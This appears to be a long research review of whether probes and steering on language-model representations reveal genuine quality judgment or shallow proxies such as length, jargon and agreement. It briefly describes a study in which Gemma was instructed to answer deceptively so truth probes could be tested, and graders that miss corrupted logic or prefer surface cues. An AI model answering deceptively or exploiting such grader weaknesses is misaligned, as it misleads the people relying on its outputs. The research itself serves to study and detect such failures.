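The features don't look much like criteria for summaries. Of Gemma's 140 features, 113 had automatic descriptions, and the largest recognisable groups were about numbers and computer code. Only a few descriptions, such as "generate coherent text", related directly to evaluating summaries. The descriptions may be poor, though, since a small language model wrote them from a few examples.

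### When the right answer is the shorter one

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, compared probes with verdicts on a much larger scale. One of their benchmarks, the adversarial part of LLMBar, consists of pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A probe on the same judges' representations matched them 84.6% of the time.

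But always choosing the shorter answer agreed about 80% of the time. So Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the part of the representations that length and eight other groups of surface cues could linearly predict, and trained the probe on the rest. It scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels. Removing the cues eliminated roughly half of the probe's margin over chance. The remaining half is evidence that the representations contain something about quality beyond these cues, although an unmeasured cue could still account for it.

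The same pattern held across eight benchmarks: probes gained more over the judge's verdict where length alone better predicted the human label, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On two of the three benchmarks where length predicted least, the probe did slightly worse than averaging the judge's verdicts over both answer orders, and on the third it did only slightly better. A large gain from probing is therefore some evidence that the labels are easy to predict from a shallow feature such as length.

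On two further tasks, the judges scored single answers against a rubric, and probing gave no advantage. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, since the judge had no second answer whose length could mislead it. But both the judges' scores and the probes' scores had close to zero correlation with human scores, so there may have been no signal for the probes to recover.

*JudgeBreak* covers 95 settings, including creative writing, summarisation, safety and ten languages. Probes on Qwen3-32B, with the layer chosen by cross-validation, chose the better of two texts 78.1% of the time on average. The best external judge, whether a reward model or GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt, averaged 70.1%. The probes won in only 43 of the 95 settings, so some very large wins raised their average a lot.

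The largest gap between probes and reward models was on creative writing that experts had rated on 14 dimensions. Probes reached 96%, while reward models scored between 11% and 15%. A score of 11% on two-way choices requires a strong cue that points the wrong way, and reversing those reward models' choices would score 85% to 89%. Most of the probe's success could therefore come from the same cue with its sign corrected by the expert labels, so the gap doesn't establish that the language model has taste the reward models lack. For example, if professionals had written most of the better texts and language models most of the worse ones, a probe could get most of its score by telling human from machine prose.

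### What the features correspond to

Researchers can also examine which features a probe uses. In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 models summarise each of 38,639 computer science papers in three sentences. They extracted sparse-autoencoder features from the summaries and trained decision trees to tell the top quarter of papers from the bottom quarter, separately for citations and for two journal rankings. A decision tree asks a short series of yes-or-no questions about individual features, so anyone can see which ones matter.

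The trees averaged 67.9% on citations and 74.6% and 73.1% on the journal rankings, where guessing would score 50%. Their features fell into four groups:

- research methods, such as randomised controlled trials
- type of publication, with surveys and literature reviews cited more often
- fields and technologies, such as cloud computing, mobile phone standards and electricity grids
- academic language and specialist jargon

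The evidence supports a weaker claim than McCoubrey and colleagues' conclusion that language models encode several dimensions of research quality. A language model needs a feature for mobile phone standards to process text about mobile phones. The decision tree, not the language model, connected that feature to journal prestige. Of the four groups, only methods seems to bear much on quality, and even its features detect whether a paper mentions a trial, not whether the trial was good. BERT, trained directly on text, also did better on both journal rankings (80.8% and 82.7%).

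A more basic problem is that probes for a model's own scores can succeed whatever those scores measure. The reward model ArmoRM has 19 separate readouts, or heads, with names such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. In an informal audit, probes trained on its last-layer representations predicted whether each head would score a response above or below the median, with accuracies from 0.738 to 0.923. The probes were bound to do well because each head's score is already a linear function of that same representation.

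Agreement with people was far worse. On 800 pairs from a common preference dataset, only the readability head reached the audit's threshold of 65%, and the helpfulness head picked the response that people preferred just 42.9% of the time. People choose a response for many reasons at once, so this doesn't show that the heads are meaningless either. The audit therefore also tested the heads on pairs from another dataset, chosen so that human ratings differed clearly on one quality and little on the others. Agreement rose from 39.0% to 95.0% for the verbosity head and from 38.0% to 85.7% for the complexity head, though on only 35 pairs.

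The helpfulness head improved to 67.0% on pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, but the safety head scored 71.0% on those same pairs. ArmoRM evidently has a good measure of how wordy a response is, but it is doubtful that the model has a separate measure of helpfulness.

### Matched pairs

Controlled pairs like these are the best available test of premise 3, that the geometry separates quality rather than a proxy for it. The investigator changes one thing about a text, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the probe's score changes. Anything both versions share at that layer, such as the constant trace of narrow training, cancels out.

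Take a research pitch on whether nurses make fewer mistakes when they choose their own shifts. A sound version assigns the choice by lottery. A flawed version compares nurses who asked for the choice with those who didn't, although the two groups may differ in other ways. The investigator writes each version in plain words and again in jargon, with phrases like "schedule autonomy" and "error-related outcomes". Here are invented scores from two probes, where a score above zero means good:

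| Version | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, jargon | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Sound, plain | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| Flawed, jargon | −1.5 | 1.6 |
| Flawed, plain | −1.9 | −1.2 |

If most of the sound pitches in the original data use jargon and most of the flawed ones don't, both probes will do very well on an ordinary test. Comparing the paired versions of a pitch shows how the probes differ. Fixing the flaw raises probe A's score by 3.6 and probe B's by 0.4. Adding jargon raises A's score by 0.4 and B's by 2.8, so probe B has found a direction for jargon.

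Testing a grader requires both edits that should leave its judgments unchanged and edits that should change them. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a software library for testing AI judges, checks that scores stay stable when an edit preserves meaning and change when an edit alters it. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues test reward models with rewrites that should leave the ranking of responses unchanged. A grader can pass this kind of test and still judge poorly. According to *Reward Under Attack*, models that grade mathematical reasoning barely react to rewording but often miss deliberately corrupted logic. *What is Good?* (2026) uses the second kind of edit, making good literary texts worse in one respect at a time, such as vocabulary.

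These tests use a model's scores, but the same pairs would also work for testing a probe. INSPECTOR and the summary study don't include such pairs, which is the main reason their results are more informative about premise 2 than about premise 3.

Good pairs are hard to make. Removing jargon may also shorten a pitch or make it less precise, as Gong and colleagues may have done when they shortened theirs. Experts who don't know the purpose of the test should confirm that the plain and jargon versions are equally good. If a language model plants the flaws, it should also rewrite the versions without flaws, or the probe might detect the rewriting instead. The test covers only proxies that somebody has thought of, so a probe that ignores jargon, length and topic could still be tracking how confident the author sounds.

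If a probe passes on unfamiliar topics and with several kinds of flaws, a proxy becomes a much less likely explanation and the likelihood ratio moves well away from 1. Such a result would show that the representation contains information about quality that a linear readout could use. Testing whether the model uses that information requires intervening in the model.

### When a probe fails

A probe that fails to detect quality provides weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because the researcher may have probed the wrong layer or token, or used too few labelled examples. The information may also be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Suppose that long novels and short telegrams are good, while short novels and long telegrams are bad. A representation with one number for length and another for genre contains everything needed to tell good from bad, but no straight line separates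 the two groups. A more flexible probe could separate them, but it would also be better at memorising its training examples.

Low accuracy may also come from the labels. *JudgeBreak* reports that all its methods levelled off at about 57% accuracy on data where annotators disagreed about quality. If labels match true quality only 57% of the time, a perfect judge would also score 57%.

Noisy labels can also make a probe look better than it is. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe agreed with the human label 75.6% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other only 64.6% of the time. This gap doesn't show superhuman judgment, because agreement between two people is lowered by both people's errors. If each person independently picks the better answer with probability q, two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.646 when q is about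 0.77. A perfect judge would then agree with one person's labels about 77% of the time, so the probe's score is close to the highest that could be expected with these labels.

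## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe can read information that has no effect on the model's output. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method. In the five-text model introduced at the start, for example, a probe that adds the two numbers in each representation gets all five texts right, but it does better than the model because it uses the second number, which the readout ignores. The probes that agreed with experts better than a language model's own scores did could also be using information that has no effect on those scores.

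### Steering and ablation

To find out whether a model uses a direction in its representations, researchers change the representations and see what happens to the output. For steering, they pick a layer and a direction v, often the difference between the average representations of two kinds of text. They run the model up to that layer, add a multiple of v, and let the later layers continue from there:

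h → h + a v

For ablation, they remove the part of the representation that lies along v. If v has length 1, the change is

h → h − (v·h) v

Here are both interventions on text C, which the five-text model calls bad because its score is below zero:

| Intervention | Representation of C | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, −1) | −2 | bad |
| Add 3 to the first number | (1, −1) | 1 | good |
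| Add 3 to the second number | (−2, 2) | −2 | bad |
| Add 3 to both (the probe's direction) | (1, 2) | 1 | good |
| Ablate the first number | (0, −1) | 0 | on the boundary |
| Ablate the second number | (−2, 0) | −2 | bad |

Steering along the probe's direction changes the verdict, but only because that direction overlaps with the first number. The part of the direction that made the probe better than the model still has no effect on the verdict. These interventions also don't show what the first number represents. If it represented text length, the same changes would produce the same verdicts.

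Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model relies on it with ordinary texts, because strong steering can create representations that no real text would produce. Ablation, which removes the direction, is a better test of ordinary use, but a model may have the same information elsewhere. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language a model wrote in, but removing it didn't completely erase the language's identity. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports an extreme case. A probe for sentiment had an AUC of 0.909, meaning it scored a random positive example above a random negative one about 91% of the time. After the researchers removed a direction for positive and negative feeling and retrained the probe, the AUC was still 0.907.

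Failed steering is ambiguous too, because a probe may rely partly on directions that later layers barely respond to. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes restricted to directions with more influence on later layers. Their median accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, but they steered better, with median improvements ranging from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma. Steering may also fail because the information doesn't drive the behaviour. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a probe could read from a Gemma model whether earlier gains and losses were settled or only on paper, but steering along the probe's direction didn't reliably change the model's choices about risk.

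Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a truth probe reads also affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to break its representations into features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how much a small change in each affected the choice between "True" and "False". The top 16 features in the two rankings had only 2 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

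The comparison favours the shared features, because the researchers selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The direction of the changes is more informative, because it shows that removing the features mostly made the model more likely to answer "False". Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy did not rise.

### When a pattern counts as a representation

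Philosophers usually hold that a pattern of activity must do more than carry information about a property to represent it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

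*Use and usability* (2026) explains why the information an internal state carries can't determine whether the state is mistaken. Someone wearing prism glasses may reach to the left for an object on the right. Their internal state still depends on the object's position as reliably as before, so it carries just as much information. To call the state mistaken, we have to consider what the person uses it for.

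Harding turns the criteria into experiments. A successful probe shows that the model's representation carries information about a property. To test whether the model uses that information, an investigator makes the property harder for probes to read, leaves other properties nearly unchanged, and checks whether the model's performance gets worse in the expected way. If the property is whether a noun is singular or plural, the model should become unsure whether to write "is" or "are". Switching from "is" to "was" would not count. To test for misrepresentation, the investigator takes a case that the model gets wrong and moves the representation towards the correct value. If the output improves, the original representation misrepresented the property.

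It is hard to erase one property without affecting others. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that about 88% of the signal that marked one kind of error on medical questions was shared with computation the task needed. Erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. A similar drop in an essay grader's accuracy might only mean that the ablation had damaged its ability to read.

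Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal pattern resembles a belief. They propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, all as matters of degree. Here is how both sets of criteria could apply to a candidate representation of "this text is good":

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Information, or accuracy | A probe separates clearly good new texts from clearly bad ones |
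| Use | Ablation makes the model worse at telling good texts from bad ones but leaves its other abilities intact |
| Misrepresentation | Correcting the representation of a misjudged text corrects the verdict |
| Coherence | "Good" and "not bad" give matching results, and if A is better than B, then B is worse than A |
| Uniformity | The same direction works for history essays and biology essays |

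A probe's accuracy can be misleading when the test texts are too alike. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes for truth were more than 80% accurate on plain statements. Accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence doesn't show that a probe reads truth either, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true". For research papers, "a leading journal would publish this" can be as coherent as "this is good".

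Uniformity may be too strict a requirement for a representation of quality, because people who judge essays well in one field may judge them poorly in another. Herrmann and Levinstein defend the requirement partly because a uniform representation is easier for people to find and use.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion on the grounds that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. These may be good objections to a general theory, but a grader's task is already fixed, and the criterion forces an investigator to say what the direction is supposed to represent. For example, a direction could accurately represent the length of a long, bad essay and still lead the model to the wrong grade.

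### An axis for what is good and what is true

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the most direct claim to have found a general direction for judgment. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model either chose between A (support) and B (oppose) or rated its support from 0 to 9.

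At each of the model's 48 layers, the researchers took the representation at the last token before the answer. They applied principal component analysis to the representations of 134 statements, chosen so that the model supported roughly as many as it opposed. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next most, and so on. At layer 28, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decision. No other component's correlation reached 0.3.

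A strong correlation isn't surprising. The model is about to answer, and its answers are split about evenly, so the upcoming answer is likely to be one of the largest differences between the representations. Lu and colleagues chose layer 28 because the components from the two answer formats were most similar there, with a correlation of 0.761. That similarity is some evidence that the direction doesn't represent only the letter A.

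Steering along this component also changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines, both when it answered with the letters M and N and when it gave a rating. When the model chose between two words, steering made it favour "correct" over "incorrect" but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "banana" and "apple". Because steering also influenced the model's verdicts on facts, Lu and colleagues named the component the valence-assent axis, where valence refers to what is good and assent to what the model accepts as true.

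They then asked the model to reason before answering. One statement was that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order. The model correctly rejected it without steering, but accepted it when steered towards assent. Results were similar for questions of fact. When asked whether toads are frogs, the model listed the differences between them if steered towards "no" and cited their classification if steered towards "yes".

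Lu and colleagues call this the subordination of reasoning. In the alphabetical task, steering the model against the truth most often produced what they call coherent hallucinations, in which false reasoning fits the false answer. It also made true reasoning that contradicts the answer more likely. In one example, the steered 14-billion-parameter model concludes that "house" comes before "ice" but still answers that the opposite statement is right. Here the steering seems to have forced the answer on the model rather than led it to argue for that answer.

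They also asked the model to evaluate 30 debatable statements in its own words. Steering moved the stance of the final answer (regression coefficient 0.785) more than the stance of the reasoning (0.467). When the model was steered most strongly towards opposing the statements, 66.7% of its responses still had sound reasoning, compared with 36.7% when it was steered most strongly towards supporting them. Part of that difference may arise because eight of the statements are conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, and there is little sound reasoning to support them.

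These experiments don't establish that the model first reached a verdict and then reasoned to justify it. The researchers applied the vector across the sequence of tokens, so it could have influenced the reasoning directly. Steering only before the reasoning starts, or only at the final answer, would help separate the vector's effect on the verdict from its direct effect on the reasoning.

### Eight models and a correlation of 0.995

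Lu and colleagues repeated the work with eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with about 3 to 73 billion parameters. In all eight models, steering changed value and sentiment judgments and made coherent hallucinations more likely on factual questions. For the alphabetical reasoning task, they excluded four models whose accuracy was below 80%, which left only Qwen models.

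The judgment axis was compared with a truth axis, defined as the first principal component of each model's representations when it was asked whether statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'" were right or wrong. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the reported correlation between the same statements' positions along the two axes was 0.995, but the directions of the axes had a similarity of only 0.640.

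Two tight clusters are enough to produce such a gap. Suppose the model's representations of two statements it accepts are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and those of two it rejects are (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Take one axis along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.6:

| Statement | Position on first axis | Position on second axis |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 10 | 6.8 |
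| (10, −1) | 10 | 5.2 |
| (−10, 1) | −10 | −5.2 |
| (−10, −1) | −10 | −6.8 |

The correlation of these positions is 240/(20 × 12.1), or 0.99, because both axes separate the clusters and the gap between the clusters accounts for nearly all the variation. If each cluster shrank to a point, the correlation would be exactly 1 for any two axes that put the accepted cluster on the positive side.

A similarity of 0.640 is still substantial, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. So the judgment and truth axes seem to share something, but "almost perfectly aligned" overstates the similarity. All eight models show the same gap. The last three columns give, for the alphabetical statements, the AUC for predicting the model's own answer from a statement's position on the axis, the AUC for predicting the correct answer, and the model's accuracy.

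| Model | Correlation of projections | Similarity of axes | Own answer | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.947 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
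| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In seven models, the axis predicts the model's own answer better than the correct one. Lu and colleagues infer that it mainly reflects the model's internal confidence, not correctness. The 72-billion-parameter model is an exception. Its answers were right only 78% of the time, but positions on the axis separated true from false statements almost perfectly, so the axis in that model must contain information about truth that the answer alone does not.

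### Judgment or agreement

The simplest rival explanation is that the axis encodes agreement, or a preference for positive answers, rather than a judgment of the content. The two explanations make different predictions when an investigator reverses the question:

| Question | If steering makes the text seem better | If steering makes the model agree |
|---|---|---|
| Is this essay good? | Yes | Yes |
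| Is this essay bad? | No | Yes |

Lu and colleagues didn't include this test in their controls. They changed the answer letters and used numerical ratings, but A always meant support, M always meant positive, and a high number was always favourable. They also didn't compare the axis with random directions. They limited steering to strengths at which the model's average support rose steadily, which partly guaranteed the effect on value judgments but not the effect on other tasks.

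The word pairs are the best evidence that agreement isn't the whole explanation, because choosing between "gain" and "loss" doesn't involve agreeing with a statement. But in about a third of the non-neutral pairs, the negative word is just the positive one with a negating prefix, as in "valid" and "invalid".

Models are biased towards certain answer words. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026), several models rarely called an action wise and, when the researchers reversed the question, usually called it unwise, so their position was consistent. Others mostly answered "no" to both questions. The layer a probe reads may also matter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes in early layers mainly track whether a sentence is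 affirmative or negated, while by the middle layers a direction that works for both kinds of sentence dominates.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed. They used conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and subtracted its average representation just before it satisfied the rule from the average just after. On competition mathematics problems, steering along this direction made the model say "yes" more often when asked whether its answer would be correct, and less often when the question was reversed to ask whether it would be incorrect. A general tendency to agree would have made "yes" more common for both questions.

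But passing this test doesn't make the direction a measure of quality. Jiang and colleagues found that correct code scored higher than code with bugs, but replacing variable names with single letters, which doesn't affect how a program works, changed the score more than bugs did. They also trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". When asked to use that word in naming parts of a program, these models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, much as they did under steering. The direction seems to track confidence, which an irrelevant word can raise.

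### One kind of goodness affecting another

A general axis of value may also make a model a worse judge. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote some sentences in which moral goodness varied independently of grammar, and others in which it varied independently of the price of an object mentioned in passing. People's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.05, while Qwen2.5 7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model rated a grammatical sentence about abandoning children −3.77 and one about funding clean water 9.29. Its ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.73 with its moral ratings but only 0.24 with actual prices.

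This supports Lu and colleagues' claim that models mix different kinds of value. A tendency to agree would not make the estimated price of a watch depend on whether the sentence also describes a kidney donation. An essay grader with the same problem might mark down a good essay because it is about a massacre.

Cho and colleagues then intervened on a direction for moral value, and the models' grammar and price ratings became more faithful. This is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, since changing the representation corrected errors and the researchers had independent standards for grammar and price. Removing the direction by ordinary ablation didn't work reliably, so they subtracted twice the usual amount, which reverses a sentence's position along the direction.

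### Physics that turned out to be arithmetic

*Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* (Buehler, 2026) distinguishes three forms in which a model can hold information. The first is readable information. In a blinded test, words decoded from a Gemma 4 model's hidden states were enough to identify 9 of 10 families of physical mechanism.

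The second form is geometric. In a set of 72 prompts, the hidden states formed neighbourhoods that seemed to follow the mechanisms, but numerical comparison explained the arrangement equally well. Buehler then compared prompts that were identical except for the direction of a physical input, such as a load rising instead of falling. The hidden states moved in the right direction for 39 of 40 laws, while controls based on wording were near chance. A researcher studying an essay grader could similarly add a flaw to an essay and measure how the essay's representation moves, which is more informative than finding that good essays lie near each other.

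The third form is causal information. Interventions moved the probabilities of the model's answers towards or away from the physically correct outcome in all 12 matched cases. Copying hidden states from one prompt to another also transferred decisions across mechanisms and answer formats. This transfer suggests that the copied states at least partly encoded a decision, such as "it increases", and not just the physics behind it.

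### A handle on the verdict

Steering is limited as evidence of judgment because it usually adds the same vector whatever the text. Suppose a model scores two good essays at 1 and 3 and two bad ones at −1 and −3, and any score above 0 counts as good. If steering adds 4 to every score, all four essays count as good, but their ranking stays the same. A large change in verdicts may therefore mean only that the researcher has shifted the model's threshold. Steering is certain to shift every score equally only when the vector is added at the final layer.

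Ablating the probe's direction can show more, because the amount removed differs from text to text. If the model can then no longer rank a sound essay above a flawed version of the same essay, but still reads and reasons as well as before, it was using something along that direction to tell them apart. The pairs must be matched for length, style and topic, because otherwise the direction could be tracking one of those instead of quality.

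Premise 4 is therefore true of some directions in language models, including the one that Lu and colleagues found, at least in the sense that changing them changes the verdict. This is reasonable evidence that the model uses the information, and not only the probe. It is almost no evidence that the directions represent quality rather than a proxy, because a model that graded by length would respond to steering just as strongly. To show judgment, an investigator would also have to find essays that the model misgrades, correct only the model's representation of their quality, and see the grades improve.

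## Why geometry and computation can come apart

Two models can agree on the score of every text and still arrange their representations quite differently. This limits what even correctly measured geometry can show.

### One function, many geometries

A linear readout computes the score w·h. Suppose an invertible matrix A changes every representation from h to Ah, and the readout changes from w to (A⁻¹)ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w. The new score is

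((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h

so every output stays the same. In the five-text model from the start of this report, the readout is (1, 0). Let A have the rows (1, −1) and (−2, 3). The readout then becomes (3, 1):

| Text | Label | Old representation | New representation | Score (old and new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| B | good | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | 4 |
| C | bad | (−2, −1) | (−1, 1) | −2 |
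| D | bad | (−4, −3) | (−1, −1) | −4 |
| E (held out) | bad | (1, −2) | (3, −8) | 1 |

The scores are identical, including the wrong one for text E, but the geometry is very different. Texts A and B, both good, were 10 degrees apart and are now 90 degrees apart. Text A was much closer to B than to the bad text D, and is now equally far from both. Text E was nearer the bad class mean and is now nearer the good one.

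The model's answers have not changed, but the standard NC1 formula falls from 0.07 to exactly 0, which indicates perfect collapse. This happens because the training texts now vary only at right angles to the line between the class means, and the formula ignores variation in that direction. The simpler formula, total spread within classes divided by total spread between them, rises from 0.15 to 1, which indicates much weaker collapse.

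The same method can produce a simplex. Before collapse, the three-class example had angles of 135, 135 and 90 degrees between its class means. Multiplying the second coordinate by √3, and dividing the matching readout weights by √3, makes all three angles 120 degrees. This isn't full collapse, because the standard NC1 stays at 0.083. Also, if the readout vectors for B and C were aligned with their class means before the rescaling, they are now 30 degrees off.

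Networks with nonlinear layers have less of this freedom, but still a lot. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits. They then altered its hidden layer until the representations of 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. They also tried changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. These too could produce a pattern of similarities that no longer reflected the task.

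### What training favours

Weight decay penalises large weights, so training with it favours some of these equivalent geometries over others. In the five-text model, the squared lengths of the four training representations and the readout add up to 61 for the old geometry and 18 for the new one. The lowest possible total with the same scores is about 12.6, and it requires all four representations to lie on one line.

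Braun and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer networks without nonlinearities. Among the networks that fit the training data, those with the smallest weights have representations that differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the distances and angles between representations are the same in all of them. Requiring robustness to small random changes in the weights also determines these distances and angles, but requiring low error on new data or robustness to input noise does not.

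In many language models, normalisation also rules out most choices of A, because it rescales each representation to a standard length before the readout. A learned multiplier for each coordinate usually follows, which still allows some stretching.

Training can select one geometry even when others give the same loss. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies a two-layer network trained to return its input. The first layer could double the input and the second halve it, or both could leave it unchanged. Training with random batches reproducibly favoured particular solutions, and label noise and the network's parametrisation influenced which ones.

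The reply explains why trained networks look so regular, but it doesn't justify inferring judgment from that regularity. The favoured geometry depends on the training inputs, the labels and the penalty, so training a model to grade by length would push it just as firmly towards its own favoured geometry. In the five-text model, the arrangement with the lowest penalty also discards the second number, which would have let the model classify text E correctly.

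A network's representations can still change without changing its outputs, which is a practical problem for probes. When Braun and colleagues let a network drift among equivalent solutions, a linear decoder trained on its original representations quickly got worse. A probe for quality could likewise fail after further training, even if the model's judgments stay the same.

### Fractured and entangled representations

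The skull-drawing networks described earlier produce similar outputs but are organised differently inside. Kumar and colleagues call the conventionally trained network's representation "fractured", meaning that separate mechanisms handle what should be one concept, and "entangled", meaning that mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. The skull is nearly symmetric, but none of the conventional network's hidden layers seemed to represent this symmetry.

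A fractured essay grader might detect weak evidence in history essays by one mechanism and in biology essays by another. It could grade both subjects well and then fail on economics, where neither mechanism applies. Kumar and colleagues found something similar in GPT-3, a 2020 language model. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they point out that more training data may have corrected it without unifying the mechanisms. Because this is possible, correct answers can't refute the hypothesis that the mechanisms are fractured. Three attempts at one question are also only weak evidence for it.

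The reparametrisation example raises the objection that the conventional network might be well organised along directions that don't match its individual neurons, so that a rotation would reveal the order. Kumar and colleagues checked this by looking along the principal components and changing the weights in random directions. The conventional network still appeared disorganised, while the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways.

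Another objection is that the comparison mixes several causes. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) notes that evolution could change its network's wiring, while the conventional network's wiring was fixed. The paper also reports a repeat of the evolutionary search in which vision-language models (which process both images and text), rather than people, chose the pictures. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the conventional one, but it had no neat separate controls for features such as the mouth or eyes.

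Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the role of wiring more directly in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They kept an evolved network's wiring pattern, reset its other weights and trained it conventionally. The resulting features were partly organised and tended towards left-right symmetry. They also removed near-duplicate neurons from ordinary networks and measured the share of weights they could change while a vision-language model still recognised the picture. For each picture, this share peaked at a particular depth and fell in shallower or deeper networks. Fracture therefore seems to depend heavily on architecture, and we can't tell from these experiments how much of it to expect in a large language model.

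Whether fracture affects a model's performance is a separate question. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's representations, and penalised the first network when this was difficult. On a picture of a butterfly, the penalty produced more regular representations with nearly the same output. On division problems with remainders, which networks learn by grokking, the fastest version reached 99% accuracy on new problems about 12 times sooner than weight decay alone, comparing medians over eight runs. The speed-up may have come from the penalty pushing the representations into fewer dimensions, rather than from better-separated concepts. Still, the result is decent evidence that internal organisation can affect how a network learns, even when the final answers are about equally good.

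### Variance is a poor guide to importance

Many analyses assume that whatever accounts for most of the variance in a model's representations matters most to the model's computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this with networks trained to report several independent features of each input. In the simplest case, the input was 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd.

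*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned an easy feature and a hard one perfectly, as measured on held-out data. Just before the readout, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters for the easy feature and no visible trace of the hard one. Still, adding or subtracting the hard feature's direction, a form of steering, changed the network's answers about that feature but not about the easy one.

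A readout can use a low-variance feature by giving it a larger weight. Suppose the easy feature contributes +3 or −3 to one coordinate and the hard feature contributes +1 or −1 to another. The easy feature then accounts for 90% of the variance. If we triple the second coordinate and divide its readout weight by three, each feature accounts for 50% of the variance, but the outputs don't change.

An essay grader can probably compute length easily, but the soundness of an argument is probably harder to compute. If a grader used both, its representations might cluster by length but show no obvious clusters for soundness, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that it judged only by length. In the 2024 experiments, features present in 10% of examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network learned all of them. A serious but rare flaw,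 such as invented data, could therefore have little visible effect on the geometry of a model that reliably detects it.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. So a new grader's geometry may resemble a trusted grader's only because both are sensitive to length and topic.

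Part of the gap arises because networks usually learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another cause is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which divides the feature's variance among more directions. There is no simple correction, because the bias can reverse. In one experiment, ResNets represented objects' shape more strongly than their colour, although they learned colour more easily.

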